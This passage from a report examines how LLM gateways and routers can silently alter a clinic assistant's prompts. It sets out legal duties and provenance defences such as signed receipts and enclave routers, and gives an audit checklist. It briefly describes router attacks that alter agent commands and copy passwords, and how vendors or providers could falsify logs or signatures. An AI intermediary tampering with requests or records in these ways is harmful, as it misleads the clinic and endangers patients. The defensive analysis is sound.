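Guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to describing the clinic's problem. NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework advises organisations to set policies for risks from third-party software and data, monitor the suppliers, and plan for their failures. A 2024 companion document on generative AI lists as a separate risk the integration of outside components that nobody can see or trace. A clinic that followed this advice would ask its vendor what happens to patients' messages. But the guidance is voluntary, so it applies to an intermediary only if the intermediary adopts it or a customer writes it into a contract. A court might treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

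### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and the 2026 amendments to the AI Act do not change it. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Usually, the clinic is the controller and the gateway vendor is its processor. The compressor's supplier is another processor, and the vendor needs the clinic's authorisation to use that supplier.

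A processor may handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions, and "processing" includes altering and erasing data. Variant A therefore looks like a breach, because the clinic never told the vendor to delete parts of patients' messages. If the vendor decided the purposes and means of that processing itself, it would also count as a controller for it. The vendor's best defence would be a broad contract. If the clinic told it to process messages "to provide the service", the vendor could argue that compression is part of the service. A regulator should be sceptical of that argument if the clinic didn't know the feature existed.

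In variant B the clinic did give the instruction, so the complaint is against the clinic instead. Controllers must take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate for the purposes they use it for. The data must also be "adequate", and the patient has a right to have incomplete data completed, taking its purpose into account. The clinic could argue that the compressed message is accurate because every word left in it is true, but a description of a patient that omits severe kidney disease is plainly inadequate for advice on ibuprofen.

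The GDPR's data minimisation rule, which companies often cite as a reason to send less to the model, requires data to be adequate as well as limited to what is necessary. It therefore supports removing Maria Lopez's phone number but not the mention of her illness.

Variant C, the rogue employee, may be a personal data breach, because the term covers security failures that lead to unlawful alteration of data. The vendor would then have to tell the clinic without undue delay, and the clinic would normally have 72 hours to tell its regulator. In variant D, the model provider is usually also a processor, so the rule about instructions applies to it too.

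The GDPR also gives patients the right to a copy of their personal data, which should include the shortened message if anyone has kept it. However, masking can put a supplier outside the GDPR. If the gateway removes names before it calls the compressor, the supplier may argue that it can't identify anyone and so isn't handling personal data.

HIPAA, the American health privacy law, has a narrower equivalent. A company that handles identifiable health information for a covered clinic is a "business associate", and so are its subcontractors. They must protect electronic records against improper alteration or destruction. Compression is arguably improper if the clinic never authorised it, but the rule is much harder to apply if the clinic ordered it.

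### Whether intermediaries need new duties

Supporters of regulating downstream companies argue that rules on model developers fail if someone else can undo the developers' work. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) makes this case, mainly about companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify models. Because these companies are numerous and varied, the paper suggests that rules requiring the original developers to reduce the risk would probably be needed, with direct regulation where downstream companies could still raise it to an unacceptable level. Relying first on the original developers works less well for gateways, because a developer can restrict fine-tuning but can't see that a gateway has deleted a sentence from a prompt.

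The argument against new duties is that existing law already covers the harm. Negligence, product liability, consumer protection, health law and the GDPR all apply to a clinic's assistant, though none of them mentions gateways. New duties would also cost small companies more in proportion to their size. The EU gave compliance costs as a reason for its 2026 amendments and noted that most EU companies are small or medium-sized. Schnurr adds that suppliers facing vague or excessive demands may refuse to sell to high-risk customers, which could leave clinics with fewer good tools.

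Cost is a convincing argument against putting every gateway through a medical device assessment, since a three-person company that sells a general compressor can't sensibly assess every use its customers might find. It is a much weaker argument against requiring gateways to report each change to a request, because reporting would cost a small vendor little and LiteLLM already does it for some changes.

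Existing law gives the patient several ways to complain after harm occurs, but apart from the GDPR's rules on instructions and breaches, little of it requires a vendor to tell the clinic that a message was changed. A narrow duty to notify customers, with stricter rules for health and other sensitive uses, would answer most objections from both sides, but it would still depend on the clinic reading the notices.

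The table gives each party's main duties, assuming that the clinic commissioned the assistant under its own name.

| Party | EU, in force in December 2026 | EU, added from August 2028 if the assistant is high-risk | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | None | None | None |
| Clinic | Tell patients they are dealing with AI; keep their data accurate and adequate; report data breaches | Assess and monitor the assistant; keep logs; make written agreements with suppliers | Health privacy law |
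| Gateway vendor | Follow the clinic's instructions; get authorisation for the compressor's supplier; report data breaches to the clinic | Written agreement with the clinic | Health privacy law, as a business associate |
| Compressor's supplier | The vendor's data duties, passed on by contract, if it receives personal data | A written agreement only if it deals directly with the clinic, on Schnurr's reading | Health privacy law, if it receives identifiable records |
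| Model provider | Document the model for companies that build on it; follow instructions when it acts as a processor | Written agreement with the clinic, if they have a direct contract | State frontier laws, if large enough; the accord, if it signed; health privacy law, if it handles records for the clinic |

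## Records that can show who changed what

To find out who removed the mention of kidney disease, an investigator has to compare the patient's message at two or more points on its way to the model. Ordinary logs sometimes allow this. Researchers have also designed signed records and sealed routers that would give better evidence, but most of these depend on companies that have so far had little reason to help.

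### What ordinary logs can prove

| Log | Text it can hold | Variants in which its owner is a suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic's application | The patient's message and the request sent to the gateway | B |
| Gateway | The request before and after compression | A and C |
| Model provider | The request as it arrived | D |

The most useful logs are the ones on either side of the suspected gateway. If the clinic's outgoing request contains the clause about kidney disease and the provider's incoming request doesn't, the change happened between the clinic and the provider, whatever the gateway's log contains. In variant D, where the provider shortens the message after receiving it, both logs contain the clause. That clears the gateway vendor, but the provider could still claim that the model read the clause and ignored it.

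The gateway's log could settle most of the other variants by itself because it can hold both versions of the message, but the vendor writes that log. Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, point out that gateways choose where requests go and also write the records used to explain and bill those choices. In variant A, the vendor's log might show the full message as "sent to provider" because someone lied, or because a programmer put the logging step before the compressor. In variant C, the employee who altered the rules may also be able to edit the log. An entry that counts against the vendor is much easier to believe, since the vendor has no reason to invent a record of its compressor deleting a diagnosis.

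Under a zero-retention agreement, the provider keeps no copy of the request it received to compare with the one the clinic sent. The provider may still be able to confirm that a request arrived at a certain time and used 50 tokens, but not what the request contained. The clinic has good reasons to want such an agreement, and it can keep its own outgoing requests, but not the middleware's rewritten versions, which it never sees.

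One way around this is a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same hash, and in practice any change produces a different one. A provider that deletes every prompt could still return the hash of what it received, and the clinic could store that hash beside its own copy of the message.

### Prompt versions and traces

Version control software keeps every past version of a file and records who changed it and when. If the vendor manages its compression rules this way, the history should show who removed the exemption for patients' messages in variant C, and whether a colleague approved the change. It should also show when the vendor switched compression on in variant A. However, the name on a change may be whatever its author typed, and an administrator with enough access can rewrite the history.

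A file's history also doesn't show which version was running when the patient asked about ibuprofen, so the gateway has to record the versions of its rules, compressor and added instructions with each request. Publishing a prompt, as xAI did with Grok's, has the same weakness, because readers can't tell whether the servers use the published file.

A trace follows one request through several programs. Each program records its own part, called a span, and a shared identifier links the spans. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires every span for a call to a model to include the type of operation and the provider's name. It recommends including token counts, the name of the model that answered and the response's identifier. The messages and system instructions are optional, and software that records the messages may let companies filter or shorten them.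 The document warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, which gives a clinic a good reason to leave them out.

If the clinic and its gateway both recorded messages, the two spans would show the text before and after compression. This is probably the easiest way to catch an accidental change. It is poor protection against a dishonest vendor, because the vendor writes its own span and nobody signs it. The recording software even has to infer the provider's name, and it can be wrong, since a service that accepts OpenAI's format may be forwarding requests to another company. OpenTelemetry still labels these conventions as in development, and they define no separate field for a message's text before a rewrite.

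### Signed receipts

Guan's March 2026 AEX proposal uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. A company that has signed a record can't easily deny having signed it, and nobody else can alter the record without making the signature invalid.

The clinic's application puts its request into a standard form, adds a random number and hashes the result. Each trusted intermediary that changes the request signs a transform receipt, which contains the hash before the change, the hash after it and a label for the rule that the intermediary applied. The last company in the chain, ideally the provider, signs a record linking the original hash, the final hash and a hash of the answer. With n changes, the receipts have to join up:

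h₀ → h₁ → … → hₙ

Here h₀ is the clinic's own hash and hₙ is the hash of the request that the provider ran.

Suppose the clinic's gateway uses its compressor openly. The hashes below are invented, and real ones are 64 characters long.

| Step | Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clinic's application | Hashes its request and gets 7a3f |
| 2 | Gateway vendor | Compresses the request and signs a receipt: 7a3f became c91e under the rule "compress/v2" |
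| 3 | Model provider | Hashes what arrived, gets c91e, checks the receipt, and signs: original 7a3f, final c91e, answer e40b |
| 4 | Clinic's application | Hashes its own request and the answer it received, gets 7a3f and e40b, and accepts the record |

The clinic now knows that this vendor compressed this message. It doesn't know that the mention of kidney disease was removed, because it can't read the text from a hash. But if the vendor later hands over a shortened request, the clinic can hash it with the same random number, and only the real one will produce the hash c91e. If the vendor kept nothing, the clinic can ask it to run the original message through the same compressor again. If the result hashes to c91e, it is the exact text the provider received, even though neither company stored it.

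If the compressor's supplier signed a receipt of its own, the chain would also separate the supplier's changes from the vendor's.

Suppose the vendor compresses the message and signs nothing. The provider sees only the shortened request, so it signs a record linking c91e to e40b. The clinic's application compares c91e with its own 7a3f and reports what Guan calls a request mismatch. The mismatch points to the vendor if there is only one gateway on the path, but if there is also a separate router, it shows only that somebody between the clinic and the provider changed the request without signing a receipt.

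The vendor could remove the signed record from the answer, but the clinic can mark the record as required and reject any answer that arrives without one. The vendor could also sign the final record itself and claim that 7a3f went to the model unchanged. AEX allows a trusted gateway to be the final signer, but the clinic would then be relying on the vendor's word, as it does with an ordinary log. A clinic that wants evidence about its gateway should accept a final signature only from the provider.

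A chat assistant usually displays its answer as the model writes it, and the final signature comes at the end. The patient may have read the dose before the application finds the mismatch. For questions about medicines, it would be safer for the application to hold back the answer until the check is complete.

### What the signatures leave open

Choosing the wrong fields to match can hide the deletion, because AEX includes or excludes whole top-level fields. OpenAI's chat format puts the system prompt, the earlier turns and the patient's words in one field, "messages". If the clinic excludes that field because its gateway adds a harmless instruction to it, deleting the mention of kidney disease won't change the hash either. It is better to include the field and require a receipt for the added instruction. Intermediaries can't exclude more fields later, because every receipt must use the clinic's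 original selection and random number.

AEX doesn't prove that there were no hidden prompts. The provider signs for the request it is prepared to explain publicly, and it could still add instructions or delete text on its own servers. In variant D, an honest provider would report a final hash that differs from the original, but one that wanted to conceal its shortening could sign 7a3f as both, and every check would pass. Signing a false record is riskier than saying nothing, because the signature would be strong evidence against the provider if the truth came out.

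Receipts also don't show that a declared change was sensible. Guan makes this point about changes to answers, and it applies equally to changes to prompts. The label "compress/v2" could describe a compressor that removes greetings or one that removes diagnoses. A vendor could even use the label "tidy formatting", and the protocol would not compare the label with the edit.

Hashes also carry a privacy risk. Someone who obtains one can guess a likely request, hash the guess and check whether the hashes match. The random number makes it harder to link repeated requests or prepare guesses in advance, but the signed record includes that number, so anyone who gets the whole record can still test guesses. Short, predictable requests are most at risk, while a request with a long private system prompt and several earlier turns is much harder to guess.

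Guan built a working prototype, and verification succeeded in all 100 measured runs. Verifying a response with two transform receipts took about 1 millisecond. Everything ran on one computer with a simulated provider, so the test shows that the method works and the cryptography takes little time, but not that competing companies would implement it compatibly.

### Routers that cannot read the text

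AEGIS, a June 2026 router by Xie and colleagues, tries to make silent changes impossible rather than detect them afterwards. The part of the router that handles patients' text runs in an enclave, an area of a computer that the processor isolates from the machine's owner. The processor can also sign a statement, called an attestation, of exactly which program is running there.

The clinic would use it like this:

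1. The router's operator publishes the source code and enters a fingerprint of the finished program in a public log that nobody can quietly rewrite.
2. The clinic, or an AI coding agent working for it, reads the code, builds the program from it and checks that the fingerprint matches.
3. At the start of each session, a small program beside the clinic's application asks the enclave for an attestation.
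4. If the fingerprint is right, the small program sends the patient's message. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The enclave forwards the message word for word to a destination fixed in the program, and returns the answer the same way.

The operator controls accounts, billing and the choice of provider account outside the enclave, but can't read the text. Keeping these functions outside limits the trusted code to 851 lines. By a broader count, AEGIS has 1,236 lines, while the nearest comparable open gateway has 10,434. The smaller size matters because the whole scheme depends on somebody reading the code. When the researchers planted ten faults to test two coding agents, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. These results are encouraging, though a malicious programmer would hide a fault more carefully.

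AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a short request. The same relay without an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave accounted for 2 milliseconds. Larger requests took longer, at 52 milliseconds for one megabyte. The researchers tried the attacks described in *Your Agent Is Mine*, such as altering commands and copying passwords. All of them worked on an ordinary router and none worked on AEGIS.

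The provider doesn't have to do anything, which is the design's biggest practical advantage. But Xie and colleagues assume that the provider is honest, so AEGIS doesn't help in variant D. Its protection also ends at the next company that receives the request. For example, OpenRouter, one of the three services they tested it with, decrypts requests and can shorten them itself.

A router that never changes the text can't compress it or mask names, so a clinic that wanted those features would have to run them before the message entered AEGIS. The clinic would then have both versions of the message in its own systems, and no vendor could switch on compression without telling it. This would make variant A impossible and variant B easy to investigate.

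The operator can still see the size and timing of each message and the number of tokens used. Xie and colleagues cite earlier work that reconstructed parts of streamed answers from the sizes and timing of encrypted data, and they note that a router's operator is well placed to try this. AEGIS also produces no portable receipt for each request, so in a court dispute the clinic would have to rely on its own record that the check had succeeded.

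### Proving the route and the bill

Wang and Tian also put the sensitive part of a gateway in an enclave, but let it convert formats and choose between providers. The clinic sends rules with each request, such as to try provider A first and allow provider B only if A times out. The operator has rules too, and the enclave permits only what both sets allow.

When the answer is complete, the enclave signs a closing record that lists every attempt, the provider's token count, the expected charge, and hashes of the request and the answer. The clinic repeats the format conversion on its own copy of the request and compares the hashes. In one test, the researchers deleted a failed first attempt from a record, leaving only the successful fallback. The checking software rejected the altered record because the rules didn't allow the gateway to start with the fallback.

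The charge follows a fixed formula:

charge = [input price × (input tokens − cached tokens) + cached price × cached tokens + output price × output tokens] ÷ 1,000,000

If the clinic agrees to pay $5 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, a request with 2,000 input tokens, 1,500 of them cached, and a 100-token answer costs $0.00575. The gateway's operator can't inflate the token count, because the enclave takes it directly from the provider. A record like this would have shown whether the relays that reported thousands of extra tokens had sent them.

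In the clinic's case, the gateway's ordinary software would handle only encrypted text, so it couldn't compress the message. A compressor inside the enclave could compress it, but only if the clinic had accepted a program that included the compressor.

In a test on a single computer without an enclave, with one request at a time, protection added 0.442 milliseconds to the slowest 5% of requests. The enclave version completed 30 live requests, but each had only one permitted route, so the fallback rules have not been tested in a real outage.

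The hashes in these records carry the same privacy risk as AEX's. The operator can also withhold a closing record, in which case the clinic would know that it couldn't confirm the answer, but not why.

### Signed tool commands

*Rewriting the Response Path* proposes a system called sign-c, which signs the name and contents of each command that a model sends to a software agent. A small program beside the agent checks the signature before any command runs. This program gets the provider's key in advance, by a route the relay doesn't control, so it treats a missing signature as a failure.

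Like AEX, sign-c ignores harmless changes in field order and spacing. *Rewriting the Response Path* reports that sign-c caught every altered command in its tests and rejected none of 694 clean responses. Those tests covered reordering and spacing, but not conversion from one provider's format to another's, which is one of a gateway's main functions. The system added about 3 milliseconds to calls that typically took nearly 18 seconds.

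The checking program also signs outgoing requests, but the signatures don't cover ordinary prose. They could protect a command to book an appointment, but the patient's sentence about kidney disease could still disappear. An optional layer encrypts the whole message body between the clinic and the provider's side, leaving only routing details readable. The gateway would then be unable to compress the message or provide any other service that requires reading it.

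| Design | What it can prove | Who has to take part | Added time in tests | Main privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEX | Which companies declared a change to the request, and which answer belongs to it | The gateway vendor and preferably the provider | About 1 ms to check | Outsiders can test guesses against the hashes |
| AEGIS | The router forwarded the text unchanged | The router's operator | About 6 ms for a short request | The operator sees sizes, timing and token counts |
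| Closing record | The route, charge and complete answer followed the clinic's rules | The gateway's operator | 0.44 ms, without an enclave | Guesses against the hashes; the record also reveals the route |
| sign-c | Tool commands arrived as the provider's side sent them | The provider | About 3 ms | The relay reads everything unless the clinic adds encryption |

Each of these designs would also require the clinic to install checking software. For the clinic's accident, AEX gives the best evidence if it wants to keep the compressor, and AEGIS is the better choice if the clinic doesn't.

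### Whether providers take part

No major provider appears to sign its answers for customers or return a hash of the request it received. *Rewriting the Response Path* reports that providers attach no integrity tags that customers can verify. In November 2026, Wu and colleagues noted that protected forwarding still needs support from a provider or an intermediary, and that outside tests can't replace it. The signature field that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning lets Anthropic recognise that reasoning when a customer sends it back, but it doesn't show the customer what prompt the model received.

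Some smaller companies offer more. According to Xie and colleagues, OpenGradient runs a gateway in an enclave and signs hashes of the answers. But customers can verify the gateway only after sending their text, and the trusted program includes the software that transforms requests.

The necessary technology already exists. Guan points out that HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 web standard, lets a server sign parts of a request in its response. *Rewriting the Response Path* estimates that a provider would need one pair of keys and one signature per response. Returning a plain hash would be even simpler, and especially useful to customers with zero-retention agreements.

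Providers may hesitate to return a plain hash of each request they receive, because it would differ from the customer's own hash whenever a gateway had converted the request's format, and customers would want to know why. Transform receipts could explain those differences, but gateways would have to issue them. A provider could start with customers who connect directly, because a mismatch there would be rare and worth investigating.

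### An audit the clinic can run now

The clinic can learn a good deal about its gateway without waiting for any of these designs.

1. List every component that can touch a request, with its version and settings. Ask each vendor in writing which of its features can alter text, and keep the replies.

2. Write about 300 messages from invented patients. Each should contain one fact that changes the right advice, such as kidney disease, an allergy or a pregnancy. Vary the length, the language and the position of the fact. Include some messages just above the length at which compression starts, and some conversations that mention the illness ten turns before the question.

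3. Capture what leaves the gateway. If the clinic controls where the gateway sends requests, it can point a test copy at a small server of its own, which records each request and returns a fixed answer. This reveals the outgoing text without relying on the vendor's logs. The model name and settings should stay the same, because some shortening rules depend on them. For a hosted router, the clinic may have to rely on the vendor's own tools. OpenRouter's debugging option covers each provider it tries, but the clinic should use it only with invented patients.

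4. Compare each part of the request separately. Software can search for the important fact, but a person should read every message in which it is missing or reworded. If none of n messages loses its fact, the true rate of loss is probably below 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. For 300 messages that is 1%, so a clinic that handles 10,000 similar messages a year could still lose an important fact in as many as 100 of them.

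5. Send the same messages through the live gateway and directly to the provider, then compare the warnings and the provider's token counts. This can reveal changes by a router further along the path, which the test server in step 3 would miss. It won't reveal variant D, so the clinic should also ask the provider in writing whether it ever shortens requests.

6. For real patients, store the outgoing request securely, along with the answer, the response's identifier, the token count and the version of the gateway's settings. OpenRouter's optional list of plugins that altered a request is worth saving too. Set an alert for any compression of a patient's message. These reports come from the router itself, so they are better at catching accidents than deceit.

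7. Repeat steps 3 to 5 whenever a model, setting or component changes. Mix a few test messages into live traffic every day as well, because a vendor can change a default without announcing it.

8. After a reported injury, save the patient's screen and stop any automatic deletion of logs. On the same day, send the vendor and the provider the response's identifier and ask them to preserve whatever they have. Then run the original message through the same version of the gateway, at the same settings, before the vendor updates it.
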